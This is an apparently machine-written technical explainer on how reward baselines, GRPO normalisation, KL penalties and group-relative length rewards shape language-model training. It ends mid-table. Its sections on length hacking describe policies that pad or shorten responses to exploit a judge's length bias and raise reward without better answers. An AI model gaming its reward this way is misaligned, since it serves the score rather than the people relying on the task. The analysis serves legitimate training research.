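# How reward baselines fail in reinforcement learning: comparing a response with its batch or with a fixed reference

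## How a comparison enters the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a person or a program scores it with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the first stages of training to make a model more helpful in conversation or better at mathematics and programming.

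A raw score is often hard to use because a 5 may be excellent on one prompt and poor on another. Most methods therefore compare each response with something else. Some use other responses that the model gave to the same prompt in the same batch. Others use a reference that stays fixed during training, such as an older model's answer. The effect on the trained model depends on what the response is compared with and where in the algorithm the comparison happens.

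### Where the scores come from

The policy is the model being trained. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. At each training step, the algorithm takes a batch of prompts, samples several responses to each from the current policy, scores them and updates the policy. The responses to one prompt form a group.

On a mathematics problem, a program can check the final answer and return 1 or 0. Nobody can write such a checker for a poem or a piece of advice, so developers often train a reward model, a second network that learns from human choices between two responses and gives any single response a score. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail the reward model used to train the Chinese chat model ChatGLM. The main part of the reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred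 and rejected responses, so adding 10 to every score on a prompt does not change it. Hou and colleagues added a term that pulls scores towards zero, but they still saw large gaps between the typical scores of different tasks. Their larger reward model agreed with human preferences on 65 per cent of test pairs, so the policy was optimising a rather rough approximation of what people want.

A judge is a language model that picks the better of two responses or grades one. Hou and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge to grade responses from 1 to 10. A win rate is the share of comparisons that a response or a model wins, and it depends on how ties are counted. Human annotators compared the larger ChatGLM model, after reinforcement learning, with its predecessor. The new model won 30 per cent of the comparisons, lost 15 per cent and tied the other 55 per cent. Its win rate is 30 per cent if ties don't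 count as wins, or 57.5 per cent if a tie counts as half a win.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

The trainer wants to raise the average reward of the policy's responses. The policy gradient gives the direction in which to move the parameters $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes response $y$ more likely, and the reward sets how far the parameters move in that direction. In practice, the trainer estimates the right-hand side from a few samples.

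If four responses score 2, 3, 5 and 6, the plain formula pushes all of them up, even the worst, because every score is positive. Over many samples this does no harm, because probabilities must sum to one, so the responses pushed up most gain probability at the expense of the others. With only four samples, the update is mostly noise. If the reward model had scored everything 100 points higher, the update would be enormous and would depend almost entirely on which responses were sampled. Subtracting a baseline, here the group's average of 4, reduces this noise. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and its sign determines whether the update makes a response more or less likely.

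| Score | Minus the group mean (4) | Then divided by the standard deviation (1.58) | Minus the mean of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −1.26 | −2.67 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.63 | −1.33 |
| 5 | +1 | +0.63 | +1.33 |
| 6 | +2 | +1.26 | +2.67 |

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean: $\sqrt{(4+1+1+4)/4} \approx 1.58$.

Subtracting a number sounds as though it should change what the model learns. On average it does not, provided that the number $b$ does not depend on the sampled response:

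$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[b\,\nabla \log \pi(y)] = b \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = b\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[(r(y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)]$$

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the name REINFORCE to the family of algorithms whose update is (reward minus baseline) times the gradient of the log-probability. Williams proved that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward for any baseline that meets the independence condition. Richard Sutton's "reinforcement comparison" of 1984, which estimates the coming reward from past ones, meets this condition. Williams also pointed out that the theorem does not establish which baseline is best.

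The group mean slightly violates the condition because it includes each response's own score. Leave-one-out baselines fix this by averaging only the other responses, as in the last column of the table. This fix only changes the scale of the advantage. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with $G$ responses, the mean-centred advantage is exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the leave-one-out advantage. With four responses the factor is 3/4, and a slightly different learning rate compensates for it.

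If all responses to a prompt receive the same reward, every advantage in the group is zero and the group produces no update. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) excludes such groups and finds that, among the remaining groups, the group mean is a biased estimate of the policy's success rate. Suppose the policy solves a problem 5 per cent of the time and the trainer samples eight answers. Any group with at least one success has a mean of at least 12.5 per cent, so the baseline is too high and the successful answer earns too little credit. On easy problems the baseline is too low, and wrong answers get too small a penalty. The errors cancel over all groups, including those that produce no update, as the paper also states.

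### GRPO and the KL term

For some years the usual algorithm for language models was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which learns its baseline with a separate network, the critic, typically about as large as the policy. Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped the critic in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and let the group supply the baseline. They called the method Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. If the rewards in a group have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a response with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

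$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

and every token of the response receives that same value. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question. Training raised their 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems. DeepSeek kept the same advantage formula for its much larger general model, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) records.

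The advantages in a group always sum to zero. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that the training loss is therefore not a reliable sign of progress. A trainer has to watch the rewards themselves or, better, some outside test.

GRPO's original objective also includes a KL term. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the term uses it to penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, explain that a reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, so the policy should keep producing similar ones. An exact checker doesn't have this limitation, so they drop the term. Lambert, in *Reinforcement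 Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that many training setups for reasoning now omit it too.

PPO traditionally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it in the loss. Either way, the penalty compares the policy's probabilities with the reference model's and doesn't measure whether the reference model's answer is any good. The penalty also makes the scale of the reward matter. Fontana and colleagues show that under AdamW, the standard optimiser, multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves training practically unchanged if there is no KL term. With a KL term, larger rewards outweigh the penalty, so the policy can drift further from the reference model.

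### Baseline or reward

The two lines of algebra apply only to subtracting a number that the sampled response cannot influence. A comparison used this way is part of the baseline and mainly affects noise. If the comparison instead determines the reward itself, for example by turning scores into wins and losses, training maximises a different objective.

The name a method carries is a poor guide to which of the two it is. Hou and colleagues wanted to cancel the uneven scores of their reward model, so before training they generated one reference response $y_{ref}$ for each prompt and used the difference as the reward:

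$$r(x, y) = r_\phi(x, y) - r_\phi(x, y_{ref}) - \beta\, D_{KL}$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Hou and colleagues call the subtracted score a reference reward and describe the difference as the target of the optimisation. But $r_\phi(x, y_{ref})$ depends only on the prompt, so by the algebra above it is a baseline. Their ablation fits this reading. They trained the 32-billion-parameter model with and without the reference reward, and the reward rose in a similar pattern both times. With the reference, it began near zero, which they credit with steadier training. The run without the reference drifted less from the original model, since a baseline can change the course of training even when it leaves the average gradient unchanged.

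A comparison with a fixed reference can instead give a reward of 1 for beating the reference and 0 for losing to it. If the reference has a score of 4, the group with scores 2, 3, 5 and 6 gets rewards 0, 0, 1 and 1. The responses scored 5 and 6 now get the same reward, and raising the 6 to a 9 would add nothing. Training therefore maximises the probability of beating the reference, which can go up while the average score goes down. Once nearly every response beats the reference, nearly every response gets a 1, so better responses no longer get noticeably more reward. This is called saturation. Plain subtraction avoids it because a 9 still gets three points more reward than a 6.

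The reward itself can also compare a response with its batch. If each response's reward is the share of its siblings that it beats, the same group gets rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Suppose the best response had scored 60 instead of 6. These rewards would not change, and the response that scored 5, which beats two of its three siblings, would still be above average and become more likely. Under mean subtraction, the baseline would rise to 17.5 and that response would get an advantage of −12.5, making it less likely. Mean subtraction still trains the model to raise its average score, to which a single 60 contributes a lot, while the share of siblings beaten ignores the size of a win.

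Such a reward also depends on the other responses in the group. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) multiply each score by a factor that depends on the response's length relative to the group's average. With their strength parameter set to 1, a response of 1,000 tokens keeps half its score in a group that averages 1,000 tokens and four fifths in a group that averages 4,000.

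A comparison can enter both the reward and the baseline, and in GRPO it usually enters both when the reward is comparative. GRPO treats the wins and losses as ordinary rewards and subtracts their group mean, which does not undo the comparison's effect on the reward.

### Dividing by the spread

GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't fit neatly into either case. Within a group, it multiplies every advantage by the same positive number, so no advantage changes sign or rank. But the divisor differs between prompts, so the division changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others. Liu and colleagues call this a question-level difficulty bias, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves the division out. They note that the usual practice had been to normalise over the whole batch, which gives every prompt the same divisor.

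For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick work out the exact effect of dividing by the standard deviation. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. GRPO's update for the prompt is $\sigma$ times the difference between the average gradient of the right answers and that of the wrong ones. Without the division, the update is $\sigma^2$ times the same difference.

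By these formulas, a nearly unanimous group moves the policy less than an evenly split one for an equal contrast, and dividing by $\sigma$ narrows that gap without reversing it. Accounts of GRPO seem to disagree on this point. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, explains that the division amplifies nearly unanimous groups and leaves evenly split groups with very little signal. That holds for single advantages. In a group of eight with seven right answers, the lone wrong one gets −2.65, whereas in an even split every answer gets +1 or −1. But the size of the whole update is proportional to $\sigma$, which is 0.33 for the seven-to-one group and 0.5 for the even split. The lopsided prompt therefore moves the policy about two thirds as much as the even split, compared with 44 per cent as much without the division.

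For large groups, GRPO performs gradient ascent on the average of $2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}$ over prompts, where $p$ is the policy's chance of success, while Dr. GRPO does so on the average of $p$. Under GRPO, a percentage point gained on a prompt the policy solves 5 per cent of the time counts about 2.3 times as much as one gained at 50 per cent. Bay and Yearick calculate that, on the 215,608 problems of the Big-Math dataset, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards raises the share of the gradient going to very easy and very hard prompts from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent.

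It is debatable whether that is a defect. Lambert objects that a hard prompt with one correct answer among many failures may be exactly the kind worth learning from, and that Dr. GRPO gives it less weight. Bay and Yearick's simulation, which used 6,000 artificial prompts and no language model, supports the objection, since GRPO improved on the hardest prompts and Dr. GRPO stalled on them. A policy that answers every prompt correctly is optimal under both objectives, so the disagreement is about which prompts to prioritize when training is limited.

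### Length

Length hacking means raising the reward by changing the length of responses without improving them. The best-known form is padding. People tend to prefer longer, well-structured answers, a reward model learns this from their choices, and the policy can then earn more reward by writing more. Hou and colleagues tried to prevent this by sorting preference pairs by length difference and balancing how often the longer response won. Under PPO, answers from their 32-billion-parameter model still grew from 306 to 380 tokens, while those from the 6-billion-parameter model shrank from 255 to 237. The growth alone does not prove hacking, since human annotators preferred the larger model's new answers. Hou and colleagues say only that length may explain part of GPT-4's higher grades for creative writing.

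A policy can also hack the reward by shortening its responses. Li and colleagues added a length penalty to the task reward at several strengths, and at each one the responses quickly got shorter while the task reward fell. The policy could earn the bonus for being short whether or not it solved the task.

The original GRPO loss can change response length independently of the reward and the baseline, because it divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 contributes −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000. Long wrong answers therefore lose less probability per token than short ones. Liu and colleagues argue that this explains part of the growth in length that others had read as a sign of deeper reasoning. They found the same division in popular open-source versions of PPO, which doesn't compare a response with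 its group. Some of those versions are older than GRPO.

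## Which policies each comparison favours: a worked toy problem

Suppose that every answer a policy can give to a prompt is equally good, and that the answers differ only in length. The judge has a mild bias towards longer responses. It prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ with probability

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(0.005\,(L_y - L_{y'})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $L_y$ is the number of tokens in $y$, and $\succ$ means "beats". Two responses of equal length are a coin flip. An extra 100 tokens wins 62 per cent of the time, and an extra 500 wins 92 per cent. Ideally, training would leave length alone here, since a longer answer is no better.

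Two responses of 2,000 and 2,100 tokens beat a fixed 500-token reference answer with probabilities 0.99945 and 0.99966, so the extra 100 tokens earn about 0.0002 more reward. Compared with each other, the two responses win with probabilities 0.38 and 0.62. Training on this second comparison makes the 2,000-token response less likely because it is the shorter of the two, even though it is already four times as long as the reference.

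### Beating a fixed reference

We start with a stricter judge that always picks the longer response. The reward is then 1 for any response of more than 500 tokens and 0 for any shorter one, so the expected reward is the probability $p$ that the policy writes more than 500 tokens. Since $p$ cannot exceed 1, every policy that always writes more than 500 tokens is optimal. A policy that always writes 501 tokens gets the same expected reward as one that always writes 5,000, and so does any mixture of the two.

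Changing the algorithm does not remove the plateau. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO and several other popular methods all maximise an increasing function of the probability of success, $p$. For fine-tuning on only the correct samples, this function is roughly $\log p$. All of these functions peak at $p = 1$, and the same holds if "correct" means "beats the reference". Where on the plateau a training run ends up therefore depends on where it started and on the details of the update.

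With the original, softer judge, the win probability never reaches 1, so the objective keeps rising with length but becomes nearly flat. At 500 tokens, one more token adds 0.00125 to the probability of beating the reference. At 2,000 tokens, it adds 0.0000028, about 450 times less. The best policy still writes as much as the token limit allows, but the plain policy gradient is very small when responses are already long.

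A KL term picks out one policy on the plateau. The term involves a reference model, which is a whole distribution over responses and should not be confused with the single reference answer. Call this distribution $\mu$, the reward $w(y)$ and the strength of the penalty $\beta$. The trainer maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[w(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$$

The solution is standard, and Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, use it as their point of comparison for GRPO:

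$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mu(y)\,e^{w(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To check it, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

When the reward is 0 or 1, the exponential takes only two values, so every winning response has its reference probability multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}/Z$ and every losing response by $1/Z$. If the reference model beats the reference answer 20 per cent of the time and $\beta = 0.1$, each winning response becomes almost exactly five times as likely, and the probability of losing falls almost to zero. The trained policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among winning responses. Under the strict judge, if the reference model was twice as likely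 to give a certain winning 600-token answer as a certain winning 3,000-token one, the trained policy is too.

Suppose we subtract from $w(y)$ a constant $c$ that may differ between prompts but not between responses to one prompt. In the same formula, this multiplies every exponential, and therefore $Z$, by $e^{-c/\beta}$, so $\pi^*$ does not change. The ChatGLM team subtracts a reference answer's score, which is constant for each prompt, so this leaves the optimum unchanged, even with their KL penalty.

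Turning the score into a win probability changes the optimal policy. The judge in the example effectively adds 0.005 points per token, so the 2,100-token response scores 0.5 points higher than the 2,000-token one, whether or not the trainer subtracts the reference's score. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer response over the shorter by $e^{5}$, or about 148. If the reward is instead the probability of beating the 500-token reference, it multiplies those odds by only about 1.002.

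### Beating the policy's own samples

Suppose now that a response's reward is its chance of beating another sample from the current policy, $P(y \succ \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}[P(y \succ y')]$. The average of this reward is 1/2 for every policy. This is because $y$ and $y'$ are drawn independently from the same policy, so $P(y \succ y')$ and $P(y' \succ y)$ have the same average, and the two always sum to 1.

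The average reward within a group is also exactly 1/2 if ties count as half a win, because the two responses in each pair split one point. A policy that writes 300 tokens therefore gets the same average reward as one that writes 30,000. The reward curve stays flat whatever the policy is learning, so a trainer has to measure progress some other way, for instance by comparing checkpoints with an old model.

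A constant has no gradient, so training cannot be climbing this average. Instead, the update treats the opponents as fixed. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, write this explicitly. Leaving out their KL term, the direction of the update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\pi'}\big[\big(P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)\big]$$

where $\pi'$ supplies the opponents and the algorithm does not differentiate through it, even if it is a copy of $\pi$. The 1/2 is an ordinary baseline. The policy takes a small step towards responses that beat its present samples, then samples new opponents and repeats. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the same procedure as reinforcement learning with a reward model that changes with the policy.

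Such a process comes to rest when no response beats the policy's samples more than half the time. In game theory this is a symmetric Nash equilibrium. Imagine two players who each submit a response, with the judge awarding the point. If both use the equilibrium policy, neither can gain by switching to another. Swamy and colleagues use the name from voting theory, the Minimax Winner. (A policy that always gives the same response also stops moving, because it never samples an alternative, but sampling something better even occasionally would dislodge it.)

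In the length example, the longest available response does better than any other against every opponent. Its share grows with each update until the policy always writes up to the token limit. The pressure to write more continues at every length below that limit because the opponents grow longer too. As Swamy and colleagues note, when a single score explains all the preferences, the Minimax Winner is the policy that is best under that score. Self-play therefore does not protect the policy from a bias in the judge.

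*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of objective, each with a KL term. In its fixed version, the opponent is the whole reference model rather than one written answer, so if the judge is consistent, a response's reward depends on its quantile among the reference model's responses. The game version always has an equilibrium, which is unique when $\beta$ is positive. When $\beta$ is zero, no policy beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time.

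Average score and win probability can disagree even when a score explains every preference. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses scoring 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$, or about 0, 2.20 and 0.69. If the policy can choose freely, the second response is best by both criteria. But if the policy must give the first response exactly twice as often as the second, mixing those two in that proportion yields an average score of 0.73, better than the 0.69 from always giving the third. The third response still beats the mixture in 50 comparisons out of 99. The mixture has the higher average because a third of its responses score 2.20. A KL penalty restricts a policy in much the same way, so the choice between score and win probability matters more when the penalty is strong.

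### When preferences are circular

The length example has a best response, but some preferences have none. Munos and colleagues describe three people who each rank three responses:

| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | C, A, B |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | A, B, C |

Each person's preferences are consistent, but two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

The optimal policy depends only on which answer the trainer picked as the fixed reference. If the reference is B, the optimal policy always answers A and wins two thirds of its comparisons, though it would lose two thirds of them against C. If the reference is A, the optimal policy always answers C.

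When the policy is compared with its own samples, it has an equilibrium at one third of each response, but it may never settle there. Suppose it gives A 60 per cent of the time and B and C 20 per cent each. Against this mixture A scores 0.50, B scores 0.43 and C scores 0.57, so C becomes more common and B less common. Once C is common, B does best, and once B is common, A does best again. With very small multiplicative updates the policy circles the equilibrium forever, and with larger ones it drifts away from it. The average reward stays at 1/2 throughout, so the reward curve doesn't show the cycling.

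Swamy and colleagues prove that if a no-regret learning rule trains a single policy against itself for $T$ rounds, the average of the $T$ policies is an approximate Minimax Winner, with an error of at most twice the regret divided by $T$. A no-regret rule is one whose average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The proof also assumes that the set of available policies is convex and compact, so any mixture of available policies is also available.

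Convergence is provably faster when there is a clear winner. The simple form of this result requires the best option to beat every other by more than a certain margin, and no other pair to be more lopsided than that margin. The length example doesn't meet these conditions if many lengths are available, because a 2,300-token response beats a 2,200-token one 62 per cent of the time, while the 2,200-token response beats a 2,000-token one 73 per cent of the time. The general guarantee still applies.

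Using an average of policies is awkward for a language model because it means storing every checkpoint and choosing one at random for each response. Swamy and colleagues' practical algorithm instead returns the checkpoint that does best on validation data, which the theorem doesn't cover. Their experiments use small choice problems and simulated robots. On three options with circular preferences, their method found the right mixture almost exactly, while training with a learned reward model usually led to a policy that always chose the same option. They also gave a four-legged robot preferences that ran in a circle around its starting point, so that each direction lost to the next. The robot kept sweeping out full circles during training, so its average behaviour was right, but no single checkpoint covered all directions.

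To make the latest policy converge as well, Munos and colleagues change the opponent. In their algorithm, Nash-MD, the policy $\pi$ plays against a blend of itself and the reference model $\mu$, proportional to $\pi^{1-\eta\tau}\mu^{\eta\tau}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\tau$ the strength of the KL term. They prove that after $T$ steps the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. This is the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty, which can differ from that of the original game. The proof also assumes a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable probability for every response, whereas a neural network shares its parameters between responses. Even for a tabular policy, the bound can be loose. With $\tau = 0.008$ and 10,000 steps, the values in their experiments, it is about 12.5, so the current policy could still be very different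 from the equilibrium.

In their text summarisation experiments, they compared the two kinds of opponent directly. They started from one supervised model, trained one policy against a fixed copy of it and another against itself, and then had a much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judge the results.

| Trained against | Wins against the starting model | Wins against the self-play policy |
|---|---|---|
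| The fixed starting model | 94.3% | 21.1% |
| Itself | 98.3% | 50% |
| A blend, one eighth starting model | 98.2% | 59.2% |

The policy trained against the fixed model loses badly to the self-play policy, as one would expect if it stopped improving once it usually beat its opponent. More surprisingly, it also beats the starting model less often than the self-play policy does, even though it was trained to do exactly that. It must have stopped short of its optimum, and a training signal that weakens as the policy wins more often would explain this. Some of the gap may come from the settings, because Munos and colleagues used the same ones for all these policies rather than tuning each one. Self-play was also no better than ordinary training with a reward model, which produced a policy that won 51.1 per cent of its comparisons with the self-play policy.

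### How fast length grows

The rewards also determine how quickly length changes, at least for an idealised update. Suppose that each step multiplies the probability of every response by $e^{\eta r(y)}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. This is the form that the update of Swamy and colleagues takes when a policy gives whole responses to prompts. For a small step size $\eta$,

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \approx \pi(y)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(r(y) - \bar r)\big]$$

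where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Multiplying by length and summing over responses gives the change in mean length:

$$\Delta\, \mathbb{E}[L] \approx \eta \sum_y \pi(y)\,L_y\,(r(y) - \bar r) = \eta\, \mathrm{Cov}(L, r)$$

So mean response length grows in proportion to the covariance between length and reward, which the trainer can estimate from a group of samples. If longer responses tend to get higher rewards than shorter ones in the same group, the policy's responses get longer.

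This rule does not depend on absolute length. Adding 10,000 tokens to every response in the example would not change the rewards from comparing siblings, because they depend only on differences in length. Responses would keep getting longer at the same rate. Growth slows if the samples become more similar in length, and it stops if they are all equally long. The reason for the covariance does not matter either, so an unbiased judge will produce the same growth if longer answers really are better. A length penalty works by adding a negative term to the covariance.

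The table shows how much the choice of opponent affects the GRPO advantages in a group of four responses. It gives each response's win probability against the 500-token reference, its average win probability against the other three responses, and the advantage that results from each probability.

| Tokens | Against the reference | GRPO advantage | Against siblings | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
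| 2,000 | 0.99945 | −1.53 | 0.28 | −1.34 |
| 2,100 | 0.99966 | −0.19 | 0.42 | −0.46 |
| 2,200 | 0.99980 | +0.62 | 0.58 | +0.46 |
| 2,300 | 0.99988 | +1.11 | 0.72 | +1.34 |

Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the covariance between length and reward is 0.018 when each response is compared with the fixed reference and 18.7 when it is compared with its siblings. Mean length therefore grows about a thousand times faster with the sibling comparison, and the fixed reference leaves almost no incentive to write more.

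The division switches it back on. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation turns the covariance into

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L, r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} = \mathrm{corr}(L, r) \times \mathrm{std}(L)$$

The result no longer depends on the size of the reward differences, only on how closely reward tracks length and how much the lengths vary. It is 109 for the fixed reference and 112 for the siblings, so with $\eta = 0.01$ mean length grows by about 1.1 tokens per step in both cases. For the original pair of responses, the two cases are identical, because the rewards 0.99945 and 0.99966 become −1 and +1, and so do 0.38 and 0.62.

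### The objective that GRPO implicitly optimises

Vojnovic and Yun work out where GRPO comes to rest when it includes its KL term. They look for a stationary policy, one that is already the best choice when the policy itself supplies the groups. They ignore GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy and plays no role at a resting point. Write $a(y)$ for the average advantage that response $y$ would get in groups sampled from the policy. Every response that a stationary policy still gives then satisfies

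$$\pi(y) = \frac{\mu(y)}{1 - a(y)/\beta}$$

The usual optimum multiplies the reference probability by an exponential, but here the multiplier is $1/(1-x)$, where $x = a(y)/\beta$. This multiplier must be positive, so every response the policy still gives has an average advantage below $\beta$.

The different multiplier comes from the penalty. Shao and colleagues designed GRPO's penalty to estimate $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$, and its value is correct when the samples come from the current policy. But training uses the penalty's gradient, which Vojnovic and Yun show matches the gradient of the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$, at a stationary policy. They write that it is unclear whether this was intended. Correcting the penalty and also dropping the division by the standard deviation makes the stationary policy essentially the usual exponential optimum.

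With groups of two, GRPO gives the response with the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the other −1, whatever the size of the gap. GRPO then maximises the probability that a response outscores another sample from the policy. Up to constants, this is the reward part of the game that Munos and colleagues study. So a comparison meant only as a baseline becomes part of the objective, and the policy is trained on pairwise wins even if the reward is an ordinary score from a reward model.

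In very large groups, GRPO's reward term becomes the average reward divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the policy's rewards. Vojnovic and Yun point out that this amounts to a KL penalty of strength $\beta\sigma$. As the policy concentrates on one answer, $\sigma$ shrinks and the penalty weakens relative to the reward.

Their formulas for a prompt with two possible answers apply to the length example. Suppose the policy can write only the 2,000-token or the 2,100-token response, the reference model writes each half the time, and $\beta = 0.1$. The first three rows below use the ordinary KL penalty and do not divide by the standard deviation. The last two use GRPO with its own penalty.

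| Reward and method | Final share of the 2,100-token response |
|---|---|
| Win probability against the 500-token reference | 50.05% |
| Win probability against the policy's own samples | 77.3% |
| Score of 0.005 per token, with or without the reference's score subtracted | 99.3% |
| GRPO on any of these rewards, groups of two | 95.2% |
| GRPO on any of these rewards, very large groups | 99.8% |

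The first three rewards lead to very different policies, but under GRPO the differences disappear, because with only two possible answers the result depends only on which one scores higher. When one answer always scores higher, Vojnovic and Yun prove that its final share is at least $1-\beta$ with groups of two and at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$ with very large groups. For $\beta = 0.04$, which they report as the default in Hugging Face's TRL training library, these bounds are 96 and 99.8 per cent respectively. They hold however rarely the reference model gave the better answer, as long as its probability was not zero. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also finds that with right-or-wrong rewards and a KL term, the chance of success converges over repeated GRPO updates to a fixed value above the reference model's.

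The amplification in the length example depends on the judge returning a graded probability. If it returns only a win or a loss, almost every pair of responses gets two wins against the 500-token reference. Both advantages are then zero, so the division cannot amplify them. Vojnovic and Yun's formula for groups of two uses the chance that the longer response gets the higher reward minus the chance that the shorter one does. Here that difference is only 0.0002, so the final share of the longer response is 50.05 per cent, the same as without the division. Rounding the judge's probabilities to two decimals would make both 1.00 and remove the signal altogether.

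Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. At this scale, even a constant of 0.0001 shrinks the advantages in the two-response example from ±1 to about ±0.52. Davis and Recht show that a larger constant moves GRPO's objective closer to the plain probability of success.

Even without the division, tiny gaps may still produce large updates. The AdamW optimiser divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so if the gaps are equally small on every prompt and there is no KL term, it can scale the updates up to normal size. It cannot do this for a single saturated prompt in a batch where other prompts have large gaps, because the large gaps set the scale. AdamW also adds a small constant to the denominator, usually $10^{-8}$, though Fontana and colleagues note that some reinforcement learning code uses $10^{-5}$. With the larger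 value, updates from very small gradients can stay small.

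## Length penalties measured against the group: Kimi k1.5 and its successors

In the toy problem, a judge compared responses and happened to favour the longer one. A length penalty can make a similar comparison on purpose, using token counts instead of a judge. Since early 2025, several methods have rewarded a response for being shorter than other responses to the same prompt. Their developers want to make reasoning models cheaper to run, because these models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, often longer than the question needs. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which DeepSeek-R1 used about 1,000 tokens to add 2 and 3, where an ordinary model needs about ten.

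### The Kimi k1.5 length reward

*Kimi k1.5* (2025) is the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Kimi team saw responses grow much longer during reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose too, but the long responses made training and use expensive. The team therefore added a length reward. For each prompt, it finds the shortest and longest of the sampled responses and computes, for response $i$ with $L_i$ tokens,

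$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{L_i - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

A correct response gets a length reward of $\lambda_i$, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest response in the group to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong response gets $\min(0, \lambda_i)$, so it gets no bonus for being short but still loses up to 0.5 for being long. If all responses have the same length, the length reward is zero.

The team multiplies this number by a weight and adds it to the ordinary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the weight is below 2, even the longest correct response earns more than every wrong one. In early experiments the penalty slowed the first phase of training, so the team began training without it and later switched it on at a constant strength.

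### Why absolute length drops out

Three correct answers of 90, 100 and 110 tokens get length rewards of +0.5, 0 and −0.5. Three correct answers of 9,000, 10,000 and 11,000 tokens get the same rewards, because the formula divides one difference in length by another. The 9,000-token answer, as the shortest in its group, therefore gets a higher length reward than the 110-token answer, which is the longest in its group.

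Two later penalties have the same property. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give a wrong answer 0 and a correct one

$$1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L_i - \text{mean}(L)}{\text{std}(L)}\right)$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover only the correct answers to that prompt, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the toy problem, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. The multiplicative penalty of Li and colleagues, called Group Relative Reward Rescaling or GR3, turns a task reward $R_i$ into

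$$R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, L_i / \bar L}$$

Here $\bar L$ is the average length of the whole group. The table applies all three formulas to groups of three correct answers.

| Lengths in tokens | Kimi length reward | Arora–Zanette reward, α = 0.2 | GR3 reward, α = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
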